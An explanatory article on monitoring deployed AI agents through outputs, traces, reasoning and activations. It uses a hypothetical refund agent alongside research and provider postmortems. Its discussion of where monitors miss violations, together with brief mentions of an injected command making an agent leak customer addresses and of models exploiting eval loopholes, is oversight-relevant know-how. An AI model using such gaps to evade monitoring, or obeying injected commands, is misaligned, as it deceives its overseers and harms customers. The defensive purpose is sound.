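# Monitoring deployed AI systems for abnormal behaviour, beyond the quality of their outputs

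## What is monitored, and what counts as an anomaly

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring how it behaves in use, rather than testing it before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts any kind of measurement as monitoring, continuous or not. It argues that tests before release cannot be enough, because controlled settings leave out much of real use and the same system can respond differently to the same input.

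The simplest form of monitoring is an output-quality check, which measures only the final result, using a customer's rating, whether the task succeeded, or another model's score for the answer. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps by calling software tools. Most of those steps never appear in its answer, so an output-quality check misses them.

### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers and pay refunds. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own operations. The company that develops or serves the model is the provider. The agent completes 10,000 runs a day, where a run is one execution of the task from request to final result. It breaks a serious rule in 2 of those runs.

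The shop's written policy requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before it opens an order. The agent may refund an item up to 30 days after delivery, only to the card that paid for it, and it needs a staff member's approval for any refund above $200. It must also write the reason for each refund in the order's notes. This last rule is for housekeeping, but breaking any of the others is serious.

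Here is an ordinary run, entry by entry.

| Entry | Type | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Incoming message | A customer reports that a $45 kettle arrived cracked and wants the money back |
| 2 | Reasoning | The policy requires an identity check before the order |
| 3 | Tool call and result | `find_customer`, with email address and postcode; one account matches |
| 4 | Tool call and result | `get_order`; kettle, $45, delivery six days ago, card ending 4417 |
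| 5 | Reasoning | Inside 30 days and below $200, so no approval needed |
| 6 | Tool call and result | `issue_refund`, $45 to the card ending 4417; payment accepted |
| 7 | Tool call and result | `add_note`, "arrived cracked"; note saved |
| 8 | Outgoing message | The agent confirms the refund and says that it will arrive within five days |

This ordered record of messages, tool calls, tool results and (where available) reasoning is called the trace. The customer sees only entries 1 and 8, and would have read the same reply if the agent had skipped the identity check in entry 3.

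The shop is invented, but researchers have been testing agents in this kind of setting for some time. In *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark with a retail and an airline version, an agent serves a simulated customer and can read or change a hidden database only through tools. The tasks come with explicit rules, on refunds and change fees for instance, as the description in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) sets out. The score of a run is

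r = r_action × r_output

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the final database matches the one correct end state, and the second only if the agent's messages contain all the information that the customer needed. This is stricter than a customer rating, since it catches a refund of the wrong amount behind a friendly reply. It is still a check on where the run ended. Looking up a customer changes nothing in the database, so a run without the lookup could score 1 as well.

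### Four places to look

The shop can look for signs of trouble in the model's output (entry 8), its actions (the tool calls and their results), its reasoning, or its internal activations, which are the numbers the model's network computes to produce each word. Which of these the shop can inspect depends on whether it rents the model, sending requests to a provider's servers, or hosts it on machines the shop controls.

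| Place | When the shop rents the model | When the shop hosts the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | Visible | Visible |
| Actions | Visible, if the shop's own software runs the tools | Visible |
| Reasoning | A summary at most, from the large US providers | Visible in full, if the model writes any |
| Activations | Not visible | Visible, with the right software |

A model's chain of thought is the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts. The large providers do not give deployers the raw text. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. A deployer can get a summary written by a different model, but on newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 it must request one. Each response also includes the full reasoning in encrypted form, which the shop can send back to Anthropic in the next request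 but cannot read. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* describes much the same arrangement, and Google offers summaries of its Gemini models' "raw thoughts". OpenAI's guide also shows where to find the number of reasoning tokens (word fragments) that each response used. This count gives limited information but is still useful, since a run that used twenty times the usual amount of reasoning on a $45 kettle would stand out.

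OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks those who host the company's open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to include the raw chain of thought in each response unless the request excludes it.

An operator that rents a model cannot see its activations, so it cannot use detectors that rely on the model's internals. The clearest example in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) is MindGuard, which detects poisoned tools (tools with malicious instructions hidden in them) from the model's attention weights, the internal values that set how much each word draws on the words before it. MindGuard did well in its own tests, but it works only where the operator can observe the model's internals. The detector the paper proposes uses the metadata and content of tool calls, which a renter has. Probes are small classifiers that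 read a model's activations instead of its text, so only the provider can run them on a rented model.

### Poor outputs, anomalies, violations and harms

A monitor's alarm about a run could mean at least four things, which people often confuse when discussing monitoring. The refund agent can produce each one without the others.

If the agent pays a refund correctly but doesn't tell the customer when the money will arrive, its output is poor. The omission is not unusual, because the agent leaves the date out of about a fifth of its replies. No rule requires the date, and the customer gets the money on time.

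Suppose a customer returns fourteen $5 mugs from one order. The agent makes 30 tool calls, where a typical run has four, because it issues a refund and writes a note for each mug separately. The refunds are correct, the reply is clear and nothing else is wrong, but the run is a statistical anomaly, which is a rare departure from the baseline (the description of normal behaviour that a monitor builds from past runs).

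An agent can violate a rule without doing anything unusual or harmful. Suppose it gives a customer a $30 refund they were owed and replies well, but doesn't record the refund in the order's notes, as a stated rule requires. Nobody loses anything, and the agent skips the note in one run out of ten, so a monitor that looks for rare patterns would miss the violation.

Finally, a customer lies to get a refund for a kettle that arrived in perfect condition. The agent checks the identity, date, amount and card, pays the refund, writes its note and replies politely. The shop loses $45, but there is no poor output, anomaly or violation by the agent. A monitor cannot detect the lie from the trace of that run, because an honest claim would produce the same trace.

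Most real problems fall into more than one of these four categories. A $900 payment made without approval breaks a rule, probably costs the shop money, and may well look unusual, even though the customer who receives it gives five stars. The categories are still worth separating because each requires different evidence. Judging quality requires seeing the answer, detecting unusual behaviour requires a baseline, detecting a violation requires a written rule, and detecting harm requires facts about the world that the system never recorded.

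Researchers make some of the same distinctions. *TrajAD* (2026) covers anomalies such as made-up tool parameters, endless loops and redundant actions that look sensible one at a time, and stresses that these do not always make the task fail at once. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, defines anomaly detection as finding departures from normal or expected behaviour, and adds that some behaviour is anomalous only relative to what someone intended or specified. On that broad definition, the missing note is also a behavioural anomaly, though it happens too often (a thousand times a day) to be a statistical anomaly, the narrower term for rare behaviour.

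*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an "SI control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for highly capable agents.) The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents. Its definition is closer to violation than to harm, since it does not require a loss. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the document's examples include unauthorised financial transactions. A separate term, "near-miss", covers events that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident.

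The definition covers only uninstructed behaviour. If a customer hides a command in a message and the agent obeys it by paying out $900, the agencies treat the payment as instructed by an adversary, so it falls outside the definition, though it is still a violation for the shop.

### How to score a monitor

A monitor is any program or model that reads signals from a running system and raises alarms. To find out how well a monitor works, someone has to label past runs by hand. Suppose the shop's staff judged 10 of 50 past runs bad and the other 40 good, and the monitor flags 8 of the bad runs and 4 of the good ones.

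- The true positive rate is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags: 8/10, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of good runs that it wrongly flags: 4/40, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that turn out to be correct: 8/12, or 67%.

Precision depends on the share of runs that are bad as well as on the monitor. When only 2 runs in 10,000 are bad, precision falls far below the 67% in this small test. Many papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, which is 0.73 here.

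Most monitors give each run a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which an alarm goes off. A lower threshold catches more bad runs and flags more good ones. AUROC (the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold) measures the monitor without fixing that choice. It equals the chance that the monitor gives a random bad run a higher score than a random good run:

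AUROC = P(score of bad run > score of good run), with ties counting half.

If two bad runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good runs score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one bad and one good run. The bad run has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. The shop can't work out from the AUROC how many false alarms to expect at the threshold it ends up using.

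*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* reviews earlier detectors whose published results vary widely. One had an F1 above 0.94, while another, a classifier for synthetic traces, wrongly flagged 66.7% of benign data. These figures don't show which detector is better, because they are different measures taken on different data.

### The NIST categories

Rao and colleagues, at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), wanted to know what practitioners monitor and what difficulties they face. They began with 23 papers and a draft list of categories, which they revised after asking three language models to classify the same abstracts. In April and May 2025 the centre held three online workshops: one for federal staff, one for invited outside experts and a larger one for members of a NIST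 consortium. The reading list grew to 87 papers by the June 2025 cut-off, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. The final list has six categories.

| Category | What it measures | What it could mean for the refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Whether the system keeps working as intended | The share of requests it resolves, month by month |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Response times and failed tool calls |
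| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including output quality and transparency | Customer ratings |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Commands hidden in customers' messages |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards, controls and guidelines | Refunds above $200 without approval |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, such as those on human flourishing | Whether some groups of customers get refusals more often |

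The categories group monitoring by its purpose rather than by the signal it uses. Behavioural anomaly has no category of its own. One odd `issue_refund` call, for example, could matter for functionality, security and compliance at once. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap.

The main finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terms for monitoring after deployment are all still "nascent", although stakeholders agreed that such monitoring is necessary. Workshop participants often did not know what to measure. They asked for baselines and for thresholds of deviation that would trigger a review, and one noted that it was unclear what the plan was once an anomaly was found. Another problem identified in the literature was the lack of direct visibility into models, including their reasoning.

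This is evidence of what practitioners found hard, but it doesn't measure how common each problem is. The centre worked from notes, not recordings, and the attendance is a little unclear. The three workshops had 33, 26 and 157 attendees, which makes 216, but the stated total is over 250. The material is also older than its March 2026 publication date suggests, and much work on agent traces has come out since. More than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on incident management in May 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they again discussed the need for consistent terminology. They also wanted records from the "reasoning layer", because ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and user identities may miss a change in a model's behaviour.

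### Five views

There is no settled method, and people disagree, roughly along professional lines, about which signal to rely on. Product teams and the companies that sell them evaluation tools tend to score outputs, since the result is what the customer pays for. Engineers with a background in fraud detection or IT operations are more likely to learn what normal runs look like and flag departures, which doesn't require a list of everything that could go wrong. Security engineers and compliance staff prefer to check each action against written rules, since checking a $200 limit, for example, requires no statistics.

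AI developers and safety researchers often favour using a second model to monitor the first, because a language model can interpret a trace in context and assess cases that no rule covers. Auditors, regulators and incident investigators mainly ask for complete records, so that someone other than the operator can later establish what happened, including anything that didn't trigger an alarm.

Few people hold only one of these views, and many working systems combine them. For example, *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) combines checks of traces against fixed properties with language models that interpret behaviour, partly to reduce the cost of running the language models.

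## The case for scoring outputs

Product and quality teams judge an agent by what the customer receives. A customer with a cracked kettle wants a $45 refund and a clear reply, and doesn't care whether the agent made four tool calls or nine. Teams can also write down the right result in advance, compare the agent's result with it, and relate the scores to figures the business already tracks, such as repeat complaints and lost customers.

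Product teams also have an argument against judging the steps. Agents often reach a correct result by a route nobody planned, so a test that demands a fixed sequence of tool calls will fail runs that were fine. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineering teams, calls such tests too rigid and suggests that it's often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". In one test from the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and served the customer better than the expected solution would have, and the test marked the run as a failure. (The airline's compliance staff might side with the test.)

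In this view, as in τ-bench's scoring, the output includes the state the agent leaves behind as well as its words.

### Reference test sets

A reference test set is a fixed collection of requests with known correct results. For the refund agent, the shop would write a customer's message, put a matching order into a copy of its database, and record the expected end state: one refund of $45 to the card ending 4417. A script then runs the agent on every request and grades the results. Code can grade exact results, such as the amount refunded. A language model can grade whether the reply was clear, and people decide the hard cases.

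Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. Two experts should independently reach the same verdict on each task, and each task should have a reference solution that passes, to prove it is solvable. Every attempt should start from a clean environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the code history left by earlier attempts.

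Scoring one attempt per task isn't enough, because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. If the agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds on all k attempts with probability p^k. An agent that gets a task right 75% of the time gets it right three times in a row only 42% of the time (0.75³). The 42% figure is closer to what customers mean by reliable.

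The team collects tasks that the agent already handles well into a regression set, and reruns them on a schedule and after every change. The pass rate should stay near 100%, so a fall suggests that something broke. The fault may be in something the team didn't change, such as the model it rents.

Graders can be wrong too. Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for reproducing scientific results. A researcher at Anthropic then found several flaws in the test, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. With the flaws fixed and a less restrictive setup around the model, Opus 4.5 scored 95%.

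### Judges on live traffic

A live request has no reference answer. Rao and colleagues list this among the main barriers to monitoring: correct labels for live data often come late, cost a lot or never arrive. So teams sample real runs and give them to an LLM judge, a language model that scores each run against a rubric (a written set of criteria).

The most detailed practical advice is in hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide by two instructors who have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. They recommend a separate judge for each type of failure that gives a verdict of pass or fail. On a scale of 1 to 5, people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and they choose middle scores when a case is hard. One judge for the refund agent might check only whether the reply tells the customer how much money will arrive and when. It should see only the parts of the trace needed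 for that check, because extra material can make it less accurate. Anthropic recommends letting judges answer "Unknown".

Before anyone relies on the judge, the team calibrates it against human labels:

1. Someone who knows the business reads 100 to 200 past replies and marks each as pass or fail for this one failure.
2. The team splits the labelled replies into a training set (10–20%), a development set (40–45%) and a test set (the rest). The judge's prompt may include training replies as examples.
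3. The team runs the judge on the development set, reads the disagreements, improves the prompt and repeats.
4. When the prompt is final, the team runs the judge once on the test set. It records the true positive rate (TPR) and the true negative rate (TNR), which is the share of good replies that the judge passes.

The test set has to stay untouched until the end. Each round of changes fits the prompt more closely to the development replies, so the score on those replies comes to overstate how well the judge performs.

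hamel.dev suggests 30 to 50 good and 30 to 50 bad replies in the test set, which is affordable but leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the judge catches 32 of 40 bad replies, its measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about two thirds to nine tenths. The guide's numbers come from consulting and teaching rather than from experiments, and its authors present their advice as opinion about what usually works.

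The two rates also let the team correct the judge's count. If a share p of all replies is bad, the share f that the judge flags is

f = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)

and therefore

p = (f + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

Suppose the judge flags 20 of 200 replies, with a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 95%. The raw figure is 10%, but the formula gives 6.7%, because nearly half of the flags are false.

### What a 2% sample can find

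Suppose the shop's judge reads 200 of the 10,000 daily runs, chosen at random. This is plenty to detect changes in common faults. The agent leaves the payment date out of a fifth of its replies, so a day's sample should contain about 40 such replies, and chance will rarely move that number by more than 11. If a change to the prompt raises the share to 30%, the count will rise to about 60 and the shop will probably notice within a day.

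Rare faults are different. The agent commits 2 serious violations a day, so the sample contains

200 × 2/10,000 = 0.04

of them on an average day, or one every 25 days. By then the agent has committed 50. Even this assumes that the judge recognises every violation it meets, and that the violation shows in whatever the judge reads.

A day without findings is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. If a share p of runs contains a violation, the chance that 200 random runs are all clean is (1 − p)^200, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. So after a clean day, the shop can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.5% of its runs contain a violation, but that could still mean up to 150 runs a day. In general, the upper bound after n clean runs is about 3/n. Lowering it to the true rate of 0.02% would take about 15,000 clean runs in a row, or 75 days of samples, and the agent's behaviour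 would have to stay the same throughout.

A cheaper judge could score every run. For example, a strong model might cost 2 cents per run and a small one 0.1 cents.

| Arrangement | Cost of judging per day | Violations the judge meets per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong judge on a 2% sample | $4 | 0.04 |
| Strong judge on every run | $200 | 2 |
| Small judge on every run | $10 | 2 |

The small judge is cheap to run, but its false alarms take a lot of staff time to review. With a TNR of 95%, it flags about 500 good runs a day, which take nearly 17 hours to review at two minutes each. The shop could send the flagged runs to the strong judge for another $10. If that judge also has a TNR of 95%, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the small one (which is optimistic), about 25 false alarms remain. But the shop also misses violations at both stages. If each judge catches 80% of the bad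 runs it sees, the pair catches 64%.

Many teams use a mixture. hamel.dev suggests running simple code checks on every trace and an expensive judge on a nightly sample. It also recommends choosing some runs because they look suspicious (long conversations, repeated attempts, bad ratings) and including some random ones in every batch. Suspicious runs yield more failures per hour of reading, but the team needs random ones to measure how common a failure is and to have a chance of finding kinds of failure that nobody thought to look for. Practitioners writing for CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, describe an automated review of completed traces that flags the ones people should read.

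Price matters because it may lead some companies to avoid monitoring. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops raised this concern.

### Ratings, live comparisons and filters

User ratings cost almost nothing to collect and can reveal problems that no one thought to include in a rubric. But few customers leave one, people with serious complaints are overrepresented, and a thumbs-down rarely comes with an explanation. One NIST workshop participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Ratings are probably most useful as a source of new tests. *Turning Fails into Features* (Wilinski and Balocco, 2025) describes how Zapier, whose customers build their own agents, turns feedback from production into reproducible tests. The company still leaves the final verdict to real users, because a narrow test set can lead it to choose the wrong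 model.

A live comparison, or A/B test, connects scores to business results most directly. The shop sends a random half of its requests to a new version of the agent and compares the two versions on a result it cares about, such as the share of customers who don't have to write again. If that share is 80% for the old version, a gain of two percentage points will usually show in one day's traffic. Reliably detecting a gain of half a point takes about 100,000 runs per version, or 20 days. The test gives little indication of why one version won, and customers may prefer a version for bad reasons. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that early users had liked but that flattered people.

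Content filters check every reply before the customer sees it, so they avoid the sampling problem. They must run within milliseconds, so they are limited to text patterns (such as a full card number), lists of forbidden words and small classifiers. When a filter finds a match, the system can remove the passage, refuse to answer or ask the agent for another reply. According to hamel.dev, teams treat a wrongly blocked reply as a bug, which keeps the rules conservative, and an LLM judge is almost always too slow or inconsistent for this job.

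### Faults that users noticed first

Output scoring should work best when the fault is in the answers. Providers have published several detailed accounts of such faults, and in these accounts users complained before the provider's own tests clearly showed a problem.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes overlapping infrastructure faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

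| Fault | What went wrong | Start and fix | Requests affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routing | Ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | August 5 to September 4 | 0.8% of those to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Some servers gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer | August 25 to September 2 | Some to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; no share given |
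| Token selection | A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration | Late August to September 4 (Haiku 3.5) and September 12 (Opus 3) | Some to Haiku 3.5, possibly some to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4; no share given |

The routing fault affected more people than the 0.8% figure suggests. During that period, about 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go back to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing sent far more traffic to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change.

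Anthropic had been running benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and trying new versions on small groups first. It gives several reasons why these checks missed the faults. The evaluations were noisy. Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged run could still end in a correct answer. Each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made the complaints look random. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the unreported conversations they needed to reproduce the problem.

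More sampling alone might not have helped much in the first weeks. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a random daily sample of 200 would contain 1.6 misrouted requests on average, and none about one day in five. A judge would also have to notice that an answer was somewhat worse than it should have been, without a better version to compare it with.

Anthropic responded by expanding its scoring of outputs. It developed evaluations that more reliably separate working versions from broken ones, and committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added tests for unexpected characters before each release, and promised better tools for investigating complaints while preserving privacy. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public status notice, marked the incident as resolved on September 17, six weeks after the first fault began.

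OpenAI had a similar experience with its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that complaints grew around a model launch in September 2025, while the main product metrics and the team's own use showed nothing wrong. The investigation found no single large cause. One smaller cause was a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also examined how hourly user retention varied with details of the requests, including the hardware that served them. This analysis and tests on each type of hardware suggested that some older machines performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed them. A business measure thus helped to locate a technical fault, but only after users' complaints had prompted the search.

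Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a new wave of complaints in spring 2026 to three product changes. Neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to reduce delays. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks, which it considered a worthwhile trade-off. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. In this case the scores showed the loss in intelligence but couldn't show how much users would mind it.

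On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages, after weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation it ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and removed the instruction on April 20. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes these instructions, and tests the effect of individual lines. It has also promised a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that could make the model less capable.

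The remaining fault, introduced on March 26, was a bug in a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Instead, the software kept clearing it on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and internal use, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Users had reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. They had also complained that their usage limits were running out faster than expected. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this, because each shortened history forced the servers to reprocess text that they would normally have had in storage.

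## The case for learning normal behaviour and flagging departures

The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning changed how Claude worked as well as what it wrote. Users noticed that Claude made odd tool choices and that they reached their usage limits sooner, and a program can count both tool calls and usage without judging the answers. Engineers with a background in computer security would start from such counts. They argue that nobody can list in advance every way an agent might misbehave, but a busy agent produces thousands of examples of ordinary work every day. A monitor can learn what a normal run looks like from these examples, and people can investigate the runs that don't fit.

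In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning hypothesised that anyone who exploits a weakness in a computer system has to use the system abnormally. She proposed keeping a statistical profile of each user's logins, commands and file accesses, and comparing new activity with it. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), by Stephanie Forrest and colleagues, applied the same approach to programs. A program makes a system call when it needs the operating system to open a file or send data. Forrest's group recorded which calls followed one another, within a window of a few calls, while programs such as the mail server sendmail did ordinary work. Several known attacks on sendmail produced combinations that were not in this record.

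An agent's tool calls are much like a program's system calls, because the agent uses them to act on anything outside itself. But sendmail follows fixed code, whereas an agent may do the same job in a different order from one run to the next. Much of the recent research is about how badly this variation hurts the method.

### Turning a run into numbers

Before a monitor can compare traces, it has to reduce each one to features, which are numbers that describe the run. The table gives some features for the kettle refund, the fourteen mugs and a hijacked run. In the hijacked run, a command hidden in a customer's message makes the agent read other customers' orders and copy their addresses into its reply.

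| Feature | Kettle refund | Fourteen mugs | Hijacked run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool calls | 4 | 30 | 41 |
| Different tools | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Orders read | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Duration | 12 seconds | 70 seconds | 95 seconds |
| Characters sent to the customer | 300 | 400 | 6,000 |

The simplest monitor measures how many standard deviations each feature is from its usual value and flags the run if any feature is too far from it. The mugs run and the hijacked run have similar durations and numbers of tool calls, so only the number of orders read and the length of the reply clearly distinguish them. Someone had to choose to measure those two features, probably with a data leak in mind, so the method still requires a little foresight about what could go wrong.

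These features ignore the order of the calls. To include it, the monitor counts how often each tool follows each other tool in past runs, and scores a new run by how improbable its sequence is:

score = −Σ ln P(next step | current step)

Suppose 98% of the shop's runs begin with `find_customer`, which leads to `get_order` 95% of the time. A refund comes next in 60% of cases, a note follows 90% of refunds, and 97% of notes end the run. The kettle refund then has a probability of

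0.98 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.97 ≈ 0.49,

which gives a score of 0.72. For the other runs, suppose that one run in 10,000 begins with `get_order`, that 10% of refunds end the run without a note, and that 2% of notes lead to another refund.

| Run | Score | Score per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kettle refund | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| $900 refund without approval | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Refund without a note | 2.9 | 0.72 |
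| Refund without an identity check | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| Fourteen mugs | 53 | 1.7 |

By total score, the harmless mugs are far stranger than a refund to someone whose identity the agent never checked. Dividing by the number of steps puts the missing check first, though the mugs still stand out. The $900 refund uses the same tools as the kettle refund in the same order, so no version of this score can catch it. The monitor would have to look at the amount as well. (A step that never occurred in past runs would have a probability of zero and an infinite score, so engineers usually assign it a small probability instead.)

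### Small changes across many runs

Some faults make every run slightly different and no run strange. To find them, the monitor can follow an average over time, such as the number of orders that the agent reads per run in each hour. A cumulative sum, a method from factory quality control, adds up small departures until they amount to something:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − mean − k), with an alarm when S(t) exceeds h.

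Here x(t) is the latest reading and the mean is its normal value. The allowance k stops ordinary noise from building up, and the maximum stops a run of low readings from hiding a later rise. A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5, both in standard deviations of the hourly reading. If the true average rises by one standard deviation, the sum grows by about 0.5 an hour, so the alarm comes after about ten hours.

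Suppose nine readings lie 0.3, 1.4, 0.9, 2.1, 0.2, 1.6, 1.1, 0.8 and 1.7 standard deviations above the normal mean. The running sum, which adds each reading minus 0.5 and never falls below zero, goes 0, 0.9, 1.3, 2.9, 2.6, 3.7, 4.3, 4.6, 5.8, and the alarm goes off at the ninth reading. A threshold of three standard deviations would not have flagged any of the nine, and would take about 44 hours on average to detect a shift of this size.

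If the readings are independent and follow a bell curve, the cumulative sum gives a false alarm about once every 930 hours (39 days). A shop that tracks twelve unrelated features this way should expect a false alarm about every three days. Real traffic differs between night and day, so the monitor should compare each reading with the usual value for that hour of the week. It also needs a second sum to catch decreases.

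### Learning from normal runs alone

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hand-written security rules for agents take a lot of work and still leave gaps. Its detector learns from tool calls recorded at a gateway, software that sits between an agent and its tools and passes each call along. Wang and colleagues call this boundary interception, and it needs no changes inside the agent. The detector receives only the inputs and outputs of each tool and the order of the calls, not the agent's prompts or reasoning.

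One of the test agents directs patients to hospital departments. From its normal runs, the detector builds a baseline as follows:

1. It compares the order of the tools across runs and gives each tool a level. The tools that handle symptoms always come first. Those for orthopaedics and psychiatry come later, in either order, so they share a level.
2. It splits each run into short units, each with one path through the levels, such as symptoms, then recommendation, then orthopaedics.
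3. A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs. For example, knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

When a new run arrives, the detector checks whether each unit has occurred before. If so, a language model checks whether the conditions hold.

Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for the clinic agent, and the same numbers for an agent that files purchase requests. Half of the abnormal runs had unfamiliar sequences of tools. The rest had familiar sequences with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. With the best language model for each agent, the F1 was 0.97 for the clinic and 0.94 for purchasing. DeepSeek-V3 without the baseline reached only 0.85 on the clinic runs. The choice of language model matters a lot. The smallest one tested, with 27 billion parameters, reached 0.74 on purchasing and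 missed 86 of the 150 runs with familiar sequences.

The published scores imply that the test used equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs, and that the two best models wrongly flagged about 3% to 8% of the normal ones. On the refund agent's 10,000 daily runs, that rate would produce hundreds of false alarms a day. Liu and colleagues also tried the detector at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in software. It caught 132 of 140 planted anomalies. In one, a file in a public code repository made the agent write its report before it finished testing. This test was more realistic, but it didn't provide a false positive rate. All these agents also follow a fairly fixed workflow, which suits a detector that learns the usual order of steps.

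In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) collected 4,275 traces from a stock market assistant and 894 from a research and writing assistant, each built from several agents. (Their counts of normal and anomalous traces in the larger set add up to 4,725, not 4,275.) They described each trace with 16 features, including its number of steps, its duration and the tokens it used. One method, support vector data description (SVDD), draws a boundary around the normal runs and flags anything outside it. It was 96% accurate on the stock market traces and 90% accurate on the research and writing traces.

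These figures are less impressive than they look, partly because many of the anomalies were easy to find. Pathak and colleagues labelled a run anomalous if it left the path an expert expected, raised an error, or called any agent or tool more than once. Repeated calls directly increase the number of steps, which was among the most influential features. The example of the fourteen mugs would also be anomalous under this definition. On the smaller set, most of the errors were false alarms. The published figures imply that SVDD wrongly flagged 12 of the 49 normal test runs, or 24%.

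### Failures that look like ordinary runs

The anomalies that SVDD missed were mostly short runs in which the agent took a wrong path without looping or raising an error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied a related problem called omission, in which an agent stops before the task is done, although it could still have finished. For example, the refund agent might look up the order, tell the customer that a colleague will be in touch, and end the run. It would have used its usual tools in their usual order, but fewer of them.

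The pair ran an agent on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the benchmark that scores the final state of a database. The agent failed 596 of its 660 runs. They replayed each failed run step by step to see whether any action had made the correct end state unreachable. They found such an action in only 66 runs, and most of the other failures were omissions.

An omission barely changes the shape of a run, and detectors based on shape did only moderately well. The number of steps gave an AUROC of 0.72, and a detector of repeated cycles gave 0.67. Run length also isn't a consistent sign of trouble. Failed airline runs were longer than successful ones, because the agent worked harder before giving up, while failed retail runs were slightly shorter.

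The strongest single detector on this set used the model's activations. It learned from the 64 successful runs alone. Just before each action, it takes the activations h, a list of d numbers, and measures how far they lie from their average μ over the successful runs:

z = ‖(h − μ)/σ‖ / √d

where σ is the standard deviation of each number. The run's score is the largest z of any step. This gave an AUROC of 0.79. When Naagarajan and Streif kept only the failures without a single tool error, which are the hardest to notice, it fell to 0.62. The agent was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that failed nine times in ten, so it's unclear how well the result would hold for the much stronger agents that companies now deploy. A shop that rents its model couldn't use this detector in any case.

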